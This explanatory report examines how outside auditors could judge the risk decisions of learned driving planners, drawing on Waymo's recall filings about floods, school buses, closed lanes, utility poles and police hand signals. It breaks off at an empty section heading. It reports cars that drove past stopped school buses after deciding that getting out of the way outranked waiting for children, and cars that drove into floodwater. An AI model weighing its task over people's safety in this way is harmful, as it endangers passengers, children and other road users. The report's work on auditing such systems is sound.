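# Auditing how learned driving planners judge unfamiliar hazards

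## Risk judgement in a learned planner, and what an audit must establish

On 20 April 2026, an empty driverless Waymo taxi detected floodwater on a road in San Antonio, Texas, slowed down and drove on. The flood washed the car into Salado Creek, but no one was injured, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026).

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together drive a car without a human driver. Its planner chooses the car's path and speed. In many current systems, some or all of the planner's behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that engineers write by hand. The planner's risk judgement, which may be explicit or implicit, consists of an estimate of how likely and how bad an outcome is, and the weight that estimate carries against the alternatives. An audit of this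 judgement must establish, from outside the company, how the planner arrives at a choice and whether it would choose acceptably in other situations. This is hardest for a novel hazard, a danger that is absent or rare in the data on which the developers trained and tested the planner. Deep water across a fast road may well be one for Waymo's planner, though only Waymo knows how often it appears in its data.

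### From sensors to a path

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) divides the driving task into five stages: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. On a flooded road, they would run roughly as follows. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record a flat, reflective surface. Perception labels it as standing water. Prediction estimates what other road users will do, including whether the driver behind will brake in time. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control turns these into steering and braking.

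Planning has layers of its own. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, separate the choice of route, the choice of behaviour (follow, yield, change lane) and the choice of an exact trajectory over the next few seconds. In the usual formulation the trajectory is the solution of an optimisation problem. The computer looks for the control inputs u that minimise a total cost

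J(x₁, u₁) + J(x₂, u₂) + … + J(x_N),

where x is the state of the car at each step. The solution must obey the car's physics, keep within limits on speed and steering, and stay inside the free space, the region without collisions.

Engineers can represent a hazard in this problem in two ways. They can exclude the water from the free space, so that no path through it is available. Or they can assign a penalty to driving through it, in which case the planner will still take that path if the alternative, such as stopping in fast traffic, has a higher penalty. When a car slows for water and continues, the behaviour looks like the result of weighing penalties, although a network can produce it without containing an explicit penalty.

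Hu and colleagues add that developers often restrict learning to the upper levels, where the system selects a manoeuvre, and keep conventional methods underneath as a safety layer. Whether to stop or go on is an upper-level choice, so in such a system the learned part makes it.

### How a planner learns what to avoid

Imitation learning trains a planner to copy people by adjusting a network until it assigns high probability to what the human driver did in each recorded situation. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Waymo, Google and Berkeley, points out that an imitator gets no explicit instruction about which responses are risky, and may therefore respond unpredictably in situations the recordings seldom contain. Floods are a difficult case because drivers who stay home during a flood leave no recording of it.

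The alternative is reinforcement learning. The planner acts in a simulator many times over, and training makes rewarded actions more probable and penalised actions less so. Lu and colleagues combined the two methods. Their planner learned to maximise

expected reward + λ × (log-probability of the human driver's actions),

where λ sets the weight of imitation. Where recordings are plentiful, both terms shape the result. Where they are scarce, the reward does most of the work. The team used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments, and ranked the segments by how likely a collision or near miss was. On the hardest ones the combined method had over 38% fewer failures (collisions or departures from the road) than imitation alone.

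The reward for Waymo's research planner consists of two penalties. One begins when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle, and the other begins within a metre of the road's edge. A flooded lane with no vehicle in it therefore adds no penalty. Waymo's present rewards may be quite different, but this one clearly shows how a hazard can be left out of a risk judgement without anyone having decided that it was harmless.

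*SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a driving simulator whose reward has ten terms, and researchers can change the weight of each one without editing the program code. The simulator models weather in more detail than most, and converts the thickness of the water film on the road into tyre friction. But the water it models is millimetres deep, and friction is uniform across each simulated world, so it cannot represent a dry road with one flooded dip.

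Developers can also simulate rare events. Waymo (2026) described a simulator that generates scenes almost impossible to capture at scale in reality, such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. This lets a planner train on more kinds of hazards, provided someone thinks to request them and the simulator models their consequences correctly.

### Modular and end-to-end systems

A modular system puts each stage in a separate component with defined outputs. When the car misbehaves, engineers can inspect those outputs to find the faulty component, which Kapse counts among the main attractions of the design. One drawback is that errors carry forward, so a misread traffic light leads to a bad path. Another is that the interfaces discard information. An object detector, for example, typically passes on a box and a label but not the surrounding scene. If a perception module reported "water"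 with no depth, the planner would have little information for judging the risk.

An end-to-end planner is a single network that developers train as a whole, from sensor input to chosen path, but the term is now used loosely. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, observe that many systems called end-to-end retain readable intermediate outputs, such as lists of objects or maps of occupied space, and are end-to-end only in that the driving objective shapes all of these outputs during training. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov similarly says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that the phrase describes a way of training, and that a system trained that way can still have modules.

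How a planner was trained matters more to an auditor than what it is called. Guan and colleagues note that failures are hard to locate when developers optimise the whole stack jointly. A network may also learn shortcuts, such as relying on the car's own speed and underusing the cameras. A readable list of objects at an intermediate stage helps, but it proves little about the decision if later layers also receive signals that nobody can read.

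### What Waymo has published about its architecture

Waymo's system has both readable and unreadable connections between its parts. The company's fullest account, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), describes two networks that take in sensor data side by side. The sensor fusion encoder quickly combines camera, lidar and radar input into a set of objects and a set of embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning emerges in training. A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes more slowly. Both feed a third network, the world decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. In training, error signals run back through the whole system.

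Waymo illustrates the vision-language model with the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lanes may be clear, but the model can contribute a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. A flooded lane poses a similar problem because the car should not enter it even though no object blocks the way.

Waymo's cars run smaller "student" models, which the company trains to reproduce the abilities of larger "teacher" models. An auditor who examined only the teacher would not be examining the network that drives the car.

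In the latest description, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), Waymo favours a few large models over many small ones and rejects pure end-to-end designs because of the risk of "black box failures". A separate onboard validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop when a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls this layer "AI-based" and says it incorporates techniques like reinforcement learning, so the check is itself partly learned and an audit of the planner would have to cover it too. Waymo does not say whether deep water counts as one of the physical constraints.

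Waymo also describes a Critic, a model that reviews driving and flags poor behaviour. Without it, the driving software would risk "grading its own homework". In the 2025 account, however, the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one foundation model. If that model represented deep water badly, all three might share the fault.

Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems had not met Waymo's safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios noted that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would also favour it over Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, which have gone further towards end-to-end designs.

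None of these descriptions identifies what went wrong in San Antonio. Waymo filed a defect report on the flood with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In that filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company left the cause field blank and did not state whether a learned part of the system was at fault.

### Two planners, one mistake

The following example is an invention, with numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A car approaches water on a fast road. Stopping costs S, which covers the delay, the blocked lane and the chance that another car runs into it from behind. Entering water that proves impassable costs L, and entering water that proves shallow costs nothing. The planner's estimated probability that the water is impassable is p. The expected cost of going on is then p × L, while stopping costs S whatever the depth. The planner proceeds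 when pL is less than S, or equivalently when

p < S/L.

Stopping has real drawbacks. Campbell reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) that Waymo paused its service there in November 2026 after robotaxis that could not navigate flooded streets caused traffic jams. Guan and colleagues warn that emergency braking risks rear-end collisions if it triggers too often.

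| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of stopping, S | 1 | 50 |
| Cost of entering impassable water, L | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Threshold, S/L | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Estimated probability, p | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| Expected cost of going on, pL | 0.5 | 20 |
| Choice | proceeds | proceeds |

Suppose that a sound reading of the same sensor data gives p = 0.02, and that a sensible cost of stopping is 1. Stopping is the right choice because going on has an expected cost of 20. Planner A uses the right costs, but its estimate of p is forty times too low. Planner B estimates p correctly but overweights the danger of stopping on a fast road by a factor of fifty. Both drive into the water, so a witness at the roadside could not tell the two errors apart.

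Better flood detection would fix A but not B, whose estimate is already correct. Even if a new sensor doubled B's estimate to 0.04, B would carry on, because the expected cost of 40 would still be below its stopping cost of 50. B needs a lower stopping cost. The wrong repair can also appear to work. If engineers cut A's stopping cost from 1 to 0.4, its threshold would fall to 0.0004 and it would stop at this particular flood, so a demonstration would succeed. But A would still underestimate the risk from water fortyfold, and it would now also stop for any equally costly hazard whose probability it estimated at above 1 in 2,500.

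More tests of the same sort do little to distinguish A's fault from B's. If A's estimates are forty times too low everywhere, it enters whenever the correct probability is below 0.04. If B sets the stopping cost too high everywhere, it enters whenever that probability is below 0.05. The two therefore behave differently only in scenes where the probability is between 0.04 and 0.05. A tester does better by varying something on which the fault depends. On a slow street, for example, B's stopping cost might fall back to 1, and B would then stop at the water while A would still drive in.

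Planners with different costs can make the same choice here. A planner with S = 1 and L = 20 has the same threshold as B, so setting the cost of stopping too high leads to the same decisions at the water's edge as setting the cost of losing the car too low.

Waymo has reported a defect that may involve either or both of the two faults. Its cars drove into freeway construction zones, which the company attributed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) to wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. The software remedy addressed both possible causes.

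The example is simpler than any real planner in two respects. A car can also creep forward, turn round or ask for remote assistance (help from off-site staff). A learned planner also may not contain p, S or L as separate quantities. If it was trained purely by imitation, nobody set S or L, and the three numbers are an outsider's summary of how the network behaves.

### Four questions for an audit

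To tell A from B, and to know whether either has been put right, an auditor needs answers to four questions:

1. What did the system detect?
2. How did it weigh what it detected against the alternatives?
3. Would it make the same choice in similar cases?
4. Did the remedy change the detection or the weighing that was at fault?

Waymo partly answered the question of detection when it told NHTSA that the car had detected "potentially untraversable" water. That description is as consistent with a risk estimate of 0.0005 as with one of 0.02. An auditor would want the estimate, or whatever network signal serves as one, at each moment as the car approached the water.

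How a planner weighs risks is harder to determine. An auditor can ask for the cost function if engineers wrote one explicitly. If the planner learned its trade-offs in training, the rewards show what the developers intended, but the network may have learned something else. The auditor then has to infer the trade-offs from the planner's choices or internal signals.

Similar cases matter because a single event might be a fluke. Deciding which cases are similar takes some judgement, since depth, speed, darkness and a lorry close behind could each matter, and nobody has a record of which ones do for a novel hazard. The probability estimates may also be less reliable in conditions unlike the training data.

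A company can prevent a repeat of the incident without changing the risk judgement. Waymo first responded to the flood by narrowing the operating scope, the set of roads, weather and times in which the ADS may drive. Such restrictions would leave A and B as they were. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports that when service resumed in San Antonio in September, updated software was meant to improve floodwater detection and adjust navigation. That description could fit a repair to A, to B or to both.

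A remedy may also fail. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* describes an inquiry that NHTSA opened in November 2026 into a software update from late 2025. Most of the recorded school bus incidents occurred after that update. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo announced a recall over closed freeway lanes the same month, about five months after it began installing the construction-zone remedy. The fourth question is whether, in such cases, the old fault survived or a new one appeared.

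The school bus inquiry is investigating incidents that have already happened. Investigators in such cases know the place, time and outcome, and can start with what the system detected there. But they see only hazards that have already caused trouble, and hindsight distorts how they judge the system's estimates. After a flood has carried a car away, a low estimate of the risk looks careless, even if 0.02 was the right probability at the time.

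An auditor working before approval has no event to start from and must choose the situations in which to examine the planner's behaviour. That selection is likely to omit novel hazards. Waymo (2026) says that its driving system undergoes a formal safety review against published acceptance criteria before deployment. A regulator could use this review as evidence, but it does not replace an outside audit because the company is reviewing its own product. A single audit would not stay valid for long, because each new software release can change both how the planner estimates risk and how it weighs that risk.

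## What manufacturers' defect reports say about the decisions

A manufacturer that recalls a product in the United States must file a defect report (a Part 573 report) with NHTSA. For robotaxis, these reports often contain the only public account of what the software was doing before an incident. The day after the San Antonio flood, Waymo said that an empty car had entered a flooded road "during a period of intense rain" and that flowing water had pulled it in (KSAT, *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road*, 2026). About two weeks later, Waymo added in its defect report that the car had detected the water before entering it.

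The standard form has separate fields for the defect, the safety risk, the cause, the order of events and the remedy. The cause field in the flood report is blank, which is usual for Waymo. The company also left that field empty, or marked it as not reported, when it recalled software over utility poles in 2024, over gates and school buses in 2025, and over freeway construction zones in 2026. Waymo puts anything it discloses about causes in the description of the defect, and the amount varies widely.

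Waymo's defect reports have the same strengths and weaknesses as medical case reports, in which a doctor describes a single patient. A good case report can reveal a mechanism that nobody had considered, but it doesn't show how common the mechanism is, and the doctor chose which patient to describe. One difference is that Waymo made the software it reports on.

### What Waymo reported about the flood

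The flood recall covers 3,791 vehicles. In its one-sentence description of the defect to NHTSA, Waymo confined the problem to "higher speed roadways" without defining "higher speed". The road in San Antonio had a speed limit of 40 mph.

The recall's restriction to faster roads fits Planner B from section 1, which overrates the danger of stopping in fast traffic, somewhat better than Planner A, which underestimates the water on any road. It does not rule out Planner A, because a car travelling at 40 mph has less time to examine the water before it must brake and may judge it less accurately. Waymo may also have limited the recall to faster roads because it considered floods most dangerous there.

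NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), describes software that may let the car "slow and then drive into standing water", but does not mention that the car detected the flood. Anyone who read only the letter could easily conclude that the car had failed to recognise it.

As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed its cars' operating scope through weather-related controls and changes to their maps. Waymo described no change to how a car responds once it meets water, although some news reports called the remedy a software update. In its letter of 11 May, NHTSA noted that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy, and it required an amended report describing one.

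It is unclear whether Waymo has filed that amendment. The updated software that accompanied its return to San Antonio in September may be all or part of the final remedy. But on 23 November the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) still described the company's response to the recall as tighter weather constraints and work on additional software safeguards.

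### Flooding after the recall

A restriction based on weather works only if there is some warning. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that a storm on 20 May 2026 flooded parts of Atlanta before forecasters had issued a flash flood advisory. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, was riding in a Waymo at the time, and the car got stuck three times. It first pulled over into a flooded church car park, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped abruptly, and got itself out after five to ten minutes. It then got stuck in water under a bridge, where an agent again reversed it.

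Knudsen's account is useful because its details differ from those in the defect report. In San Antonio the car slowed for the water. On the second occasion in Atlanta it apparently did not, which suggests that the system either missed the water or rated it as harmless. Under the bridge, cars in the left lane were getting through fairly easily, but the Waymo took the right lane, which had more water. Taking either lane meant continuing to drive, so an excessive bias against stopping cannot explain that choice. A poor estimate of depth could explain it, as could a preference for the right lane because of a coming turn. One passenger's recollection is weak evidence, but it suggests that Planner B's fault does not fully explain the cars' decisions.

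The newspaper also asked how a car would respond to flooding from another cause, such as a burst water main. Waymo did not answer. Such flooding is the weak point of the interim remedy, because no weather alert precedes a burst pipe.

Waymo said that only one car in Atlanta needed recovery and that the storm had temporarily held up "a handful" of others. Videos showed one car stalled with water close to its headlights, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). The company paused service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities.

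Some cars have instead seemed too cautious. Traffic Technology Today reported that a Waymo stalled at water on North Lamar Boulevard in Austin in early May while, according to witnesses, human drivers in the next lane passed without difficulty. But the water in the Waymo's lane may have been deeper, and the fact that other drivers got through doesn't show that entering the flood was sensible.

San Francisco had 58.7 mm of rain on 18 November, the most for that date since 1918, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). The mayor, Daniel Lurie, said that at least five Waymos had stopped in flooded streets. One stopped at an intersection and blocked the lane with the least water. Another broke down on a flooded stretch of Bayshore Boulevard. A passenger, Amy Gutiérrez, described half an hour of failed attempts before staff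 remotely moved her car to the right-hand lane.

Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* (2026) describes the cars as seemingly "unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water. Viewers can't tell which from a video, because a stopped car looks the same whether water has disabled it, its planner has rated the water ahead as too deep, or it is waiting for remote assistance. If the September software lowered the level of risk at which a car stops for water, it could have caused some of these blockages while reducing the number of cars that end up in creeks. Waymo has published nothing that confirms or rules this out.

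Five days later Waymo again dealt with the hazard by keeping its cars off the road, pausing its San Francisco service at 4 a.m., ahead of forecast storms.

### School buses: a cause, a remedy and more incidents

Waymo's fullest explanation of a defect's cause concerns cars that drove past stopped school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, the company traced the behaviour to a software release of 20 August 2025. Its cars already had features to stop them holding up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. The release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. It then "reasoned that it should proceed", in Waymo's words, while the bus still had its red lights flashing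 or its stop arm out.

The car had recognised the bus and was stopping or had stopped for it, so detection was not the main problem. The failure combined a mistaken prediction with an order of priorities in which getting out of the way could outrank waiting for children to cross. Waymo says that the features for giving way were present before August but did not cause this behaviour until the predictions changed. An auditor who tested the July software could have seen it wait correctly at many buses and approved it. The fault in how it weighed priorities would already have been there, and a change to another part of the system exposed it.

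The remedy, which Waymo installed between 5 and 17 November 2025, changed the priorities so that a car should no longer put moving aside above staying put for a school bus with its signals on. Waymo also mentioned other improvements to behaviour around school buses, but did not say whether it had corrected the predictions. If it had not, its cars might still wrongly determine that they are in the way in other situations where moving aside remains the priority, such as with a fire engine.

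Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and knew of no collisions. Other incidents fit its account less well. Atlanta's public schools had reported six cases since May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). If the first was in May, it happened about three months before the August release. In an incident that prompted an early NHTSA investigation, the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove down its left side, passing close to children who were getting off.

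Incidents also continued after the remedy. On 20 November 2025 Austin's school district wrote that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended" and demanded that the cars stay off the roads while children travel to and from school (Austin ISD, 2025). The district later produced a video from 1 December in which a Waymo passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. Waymo's defect report, filed on 10 December, did not mention that case. Waymo may have judged that the cause was different, which would make the omission consistent with the form's purpose, but it left readers with the impression that the problem had ended. By late January the district had documented 23 illegal passes, Education Week (2026) reported.

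At least one later incident had a different cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a car in Austin stopped for a bus in January 2026 and sent remote assistance a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The agent wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Even if Waymo's explanation of the autumn incidents is correct and its remedy works as described, reordering the planner's priorities would not have corrected the agent's answer, and the car would still have passed the bus.

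The NHTSA inquiry mentioned in section 1 is a recall query, RQ26006, which the agency opened on 6 November 2026. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and the agency will also investigate what caused the incidents that followed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Opening a recall query does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's document, NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

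Without the number, the fact that most incidents followed the remedy is hard to interpret. Suppose that ten occurred in the nine weeks between mid-September 2025, when the August software was in wide use, and 17 November. Some 36 school weeks followed before NHTSA opened the query. If the remedy did nothing, about 40 more incidents would have occurred in that time. If it cut the weekly rate by 70%, there would have been about 12, which is still a majority of the 22 in total. Growth in the number of cars would raise both figures. These numbers are invented, but they show that NHTSA's statement is compatible with both a remedy that did nothing and one that removed most of the problem.

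Waymo replied to the query that it has "received no citations since March 2026". Citations undercount the behaviour, since none followed the first known event in Waymo's own chronology, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus on 22 September 2025. The period since March also includes the summer holidays. But Austin's buses carry cameras and the district had been reporting violations to the police, so an absence of citations in term time would be fair evidence of improvement. It would not show whether the improvement came from the November remedy, a later release or better answers from remote assistance.

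### Construction zones and the meaning of "and/or"

The recall over freeway construction zones covers 3,871 vehicles. It began with six cars in Phoenix that drove past ramp closure signs, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars recognise and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo told NHTSA that it restricted freeway driving again until it could identify and address the root causes.

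For Phoenix, Waymo said plainly that the cars did not recognise the signs. For the Bay Area, as quoted in section 1, it said that the system wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. That could mean that some of the seven cars had one fault and some had the other, or that both faults occurred in the same car, for instance if the planner gave weak evidence of a construction zone less weight than strong evidence of danger from traffic behind. Waymo may also not have known which faults occurred. An auditor would follow up differently on each reading, and might ask for a list of cars and faults if the faults varied by car, or for a better method of diagnosis if Waymo did not know. Waymo also did not name the "other freeway hazards", so an outsider cannot recreate the conflict that the planner supposedly resolved badly.

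Waymo used "and/or" in its first report to NHTSA, on 17 June, when the remedy was still a general promise to improve performance around construction zones. It kept the wording in the amended report of 2 July, after it had updated every driverless car and resumed freeway trips. By then it could list changes that improved recognition of the zones, gave them more appropriate priority over other hazards and reduced speed when a car detects that it may be inside one. It had also expanded remote assistance for cars that enter a zone. Combining changes like this is sensible engineering, but it makes auditing harder, because nobody outside Waymo could have told which change was responsible if the incidents had stopped.

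Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, without causing a collision or injury. Waymo then recalled 4,488 vehicles (recall 26E086). It attributed the incidents to what The Straits Times called "unusual circumstances". Waymo has no final remedy yet. In the meantime, it is keeping its cars off freeways nationwide, a step it took after California barred them from freeways in the state. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* adds that one car tried to drive around a highway patrol vehicle that was deliberately holding back traffic.

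Waymo listed 13 entries in its spring report and 11 in the autumn one. Without the number of freeway miles driven in each period, these counts cannot show whether the June remedy reduced the rate. It is also unclear whether the defect is the same, because the label changed from construction zones to closed lanes. If the June software learned to recognise the usual arrangement of signs and cones, a lane that a road crew or the police had closed in another way might count as a novel hazard. The remedy would then have worked on the cases it was made for but not on similar ones.

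### An officer who disappeared from view

Waymo filed a recall about hand signals, 26E087, on the same day as its recall about closed lanes. It followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. Waymo completed a software update on 6 November.

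The system perceived the officer's signal correctly and gave it enough weight to stop, but seems to have no longer followed the instruction once the officer was out of sight. This failure therefore does not fit well into a division between detecting and weighing. An auditor who checked only what the car detected when it moved would find a clear intersection, which is accurate but misleading, so the record has to go back far enough to include the officer.

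### Poles, gates and the most specific clue

An older report comes closest to describing how the system itself judged a risk. On 21 May 2024, a Waymo that was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, Waymo listed four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision to be possible. The pole was within the road's boundaries, with no hard edge on the map between it and the driveable surface. The perception system had given it "a low damage score". It was in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else near it that the car would have avoided.

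The damage score presumably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do. If so, it corresponds to part of the cost L in the example of the two planners, and in 2024 Waymo's system stored it as a separate quantity that engineers could read. An auditor could have asked for its value for this pole, for other poles and for objects of similar shape. Waymo did not give the value in the report or explain why it was low. The system's architecture has changed since, and people outside the company don't know whether a comparable score exists today or whether water has one.

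Waymo's remedy was new software that improved the response to poles and new maps that placed a hard road edge between the poles and the driveable surface. The edge puts the poles outside the area where the planner may drive, so the car should avoid them whatever their damage scores. The map change does not protect against a badly scored object that is not on the map.

Waymo disclosed much less about collisions with gates and chains. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers 1,212 vehicles, it attributed them to how the system detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection". This is the difference between Planner A and Planner B, and Waymo did not say which was the cause. It described the remedy only as a new software update.

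### How the reports score on the four questions

The table scores each report by how well it would let an outsider answer the four audit questions from section 1. The entries for closed lanes and hand signals are based on press accounts of the filings, so "not reported" in those entries means not reported in the press accounts. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts the construction-zone recall as Waymo's sixth. The two from November bring the total to eight, and the table covers seven of them.

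| Recall | What did the system detect? | How did it weigh this? | Same choice in similar cases? | Did the remedy change what was at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poles, 24E-049 | Yes: a pole or similar object | Partly: low damage score, no value | Partly: four conditions | Partly: new map and software, effect on the score unknown |
| Gates and chains, 25E-034 | No | No | No | No: an unspecified update |
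| School buses, 25E084 | Yes: a stopped school bus | Yes: moving aside outranked waiting | Partly: link to one software release | Partly: new priorities, predictions not mentioned |
| Floods, 26E026 | Partly: possibly impassable water, no probability | No | Partly: faster roads only | No: interim limits on where and when cars drive |
| Construction zones, 26E035 | Partly: missed signs in Phoenix, Bay Area unclear | Partly: possibly too much weight on other hazards | No | Partly: changes for both possible faults |
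| Closed lanes, 26E086 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | No: interim withdrawal from freeways |
| Hand signals, 26E087 | Partly: an officer, then a clear intersection | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

No report gets a full "yes" on similar cases, which is unsurprising because the form covers a defect that has already appeared. The pole report does best because its four conditions are specific enough to build tests from, for example by varying the damage score while leaving the pole where it is. "Higher speed roadways" in the flood report is too vague for this, because a tester would not know whether 35 mph counts.

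The school bus report has the best scores, but its remedy is the one NHTSA is now questioning. A clear causal account therefore does not guarantee that the behaviour will stop, but it makes the failure easier to investigate. An investigator can check whether a later car also determined that it was in the way and, if not, look for another cause.

### Who writes the account, and which cases reach it

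Waymo writes these reports about its own product, from records that only it holds, and includes no logs, internal values or replays that would let a reader check its explanation. When Waymo wrote that the ADS "reasoned" that it should proceed, the company may have read this directly from an explicit rule, or its engineers may have inferred it from the car's behaviour. An auditor would trust a direct reading much more than an inference, but Waymo does not say in the report which it was.

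NHTSA reviews the form, but in its letter about the flood report, the only missing item it required was the description of the remedy. It did not comment on the empty cause field. If the regulator accepts a report without a diagnosis, manufacturers have little reason to volunteer one that could embarrass them or help someone suing them.

Waymo also largely chooses which cases are reported, because its Safety Board decides whether a problem warrants a recall. The process can be slow. NHTSA opened an investigation of collisions with gates and similar objects in May 2024. Waymo had already identified such collisions as an area for improvement, but its board didn't decide on a recall until May 2025, after 16 collisions were known and months after the whole fleet had received new software. The hand-signal report came more than six months after the crash it describes.

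A report's list of events may be incomplete. Another empty Waymo was pulled from high water in San Antonio on 4 April 2026, according to Traffic Technology Today, but Waymo's chronology of the flood defect starts on 20 April. Perhaps the speed limit on the earlier road was too low for the recall to apply. In the construction-zone report, Waymo says it restricted freeway driving after considering the seven Bay Area entries "and other events", which it does not describe.

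The largest gap in these reports is that they omit successes. Waymo reported one car that drove into deep water on a fast road, but not how often its cars stopped at such water or drove through water that proved shallow. Without the planner's estimates from those other encounters, an auditor cannot tell whether the planner routinely misjudges floods or was unlucky once.

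## What recorded driving data can reconstruct

The estimates missing from Waymo's defect reports may well exist in the company's logs. Engineers record the output of each part of an ADS so that they can trace faults. Where those outputs are readable, the log of a single trip can include:

- raw sensor data, along with the car's speed, steering and braking
- detected objects, each with a class such as "cyclist" and a confidence, which is the system's estimate that the class is right
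- the predicted movements of other road users
- the candidate paths that the planner considered, with a score for each
- the chosen path, and any change that a later safety check made to it
- the versions of the software and map in use
- messages between the car and remote assistance, with the images the agent saw

An auditor would use the detections to see what the system registered and the scores to see how it rated the alternatives. The software version matters because a fault may appear in one release but not the previous one, as Waymo reported for its school bus predictions.

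Cameras and lidar produce too much data for a company to keep all of it from thousands of cars. Crash recorders hold only the latest data in a buffer, overwriting it as new data arrives and saving a copy when a trigger such as a collision occurs. A car that stops correctly at a flood or passes a school bus without hitting anyone may never set off a trigger. If a company's own logging works in a similar way, it is most likely to lose the uneventful cases that an auditor needs for comparison. It is unclear how many of these cases Waymo keeps.

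### What the rules require

An ordinary event data recorder stores facts about the vehicle. The EU's rules for these recorders, on EUR-Lex, define entries such as whether the anti-lock brakes were active and whether the airbag warning lamp was on. An investigator could use such data to work out when a car braked near water, but not whether it had detected the water. California requires self-driving cars to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, but not what the system computed from it.

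The most demanding rules are new. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted a regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. It requires cars to carry a data storage system that records safety-relevant data and keeps it available for oversight, according to UN News (2026). The regulation does not bind the United States, which has not joined the underlying agreement.

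A UN working group has been deciding what the recorder must store. In February it approved definitions for detected objects (GlobalAutoRegs, *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving*, 2026). It also agreed to require images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after a trigger (GlobalAutoRegs, entry on the proposal). In May the group was still planning guidance on what "readily accessible" data means (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

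At 40 mph a car covers about 125 metres in seven seconds, so the images would include most of an approach to a flooded dip. They would be less useful when a car waits half a minute at a school bus and then drives on, because they would begin in the middle of the wait unless something triggered the recorder when the car first stopped.

According to TRL, a British transport research organisation, investigators can use this kind of recorder to establish whether the ADS or a person was driving, whether the system followed the right procedure when it fell back to a safe stop, and how it braked and signalled as a situation developed. These records cover what the car did, but the planner's scores for rejected paths, and any probabilities behind them, apparently remain with the manufacturer unless a regulator demands them.

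### NHTSA's request to Waymo

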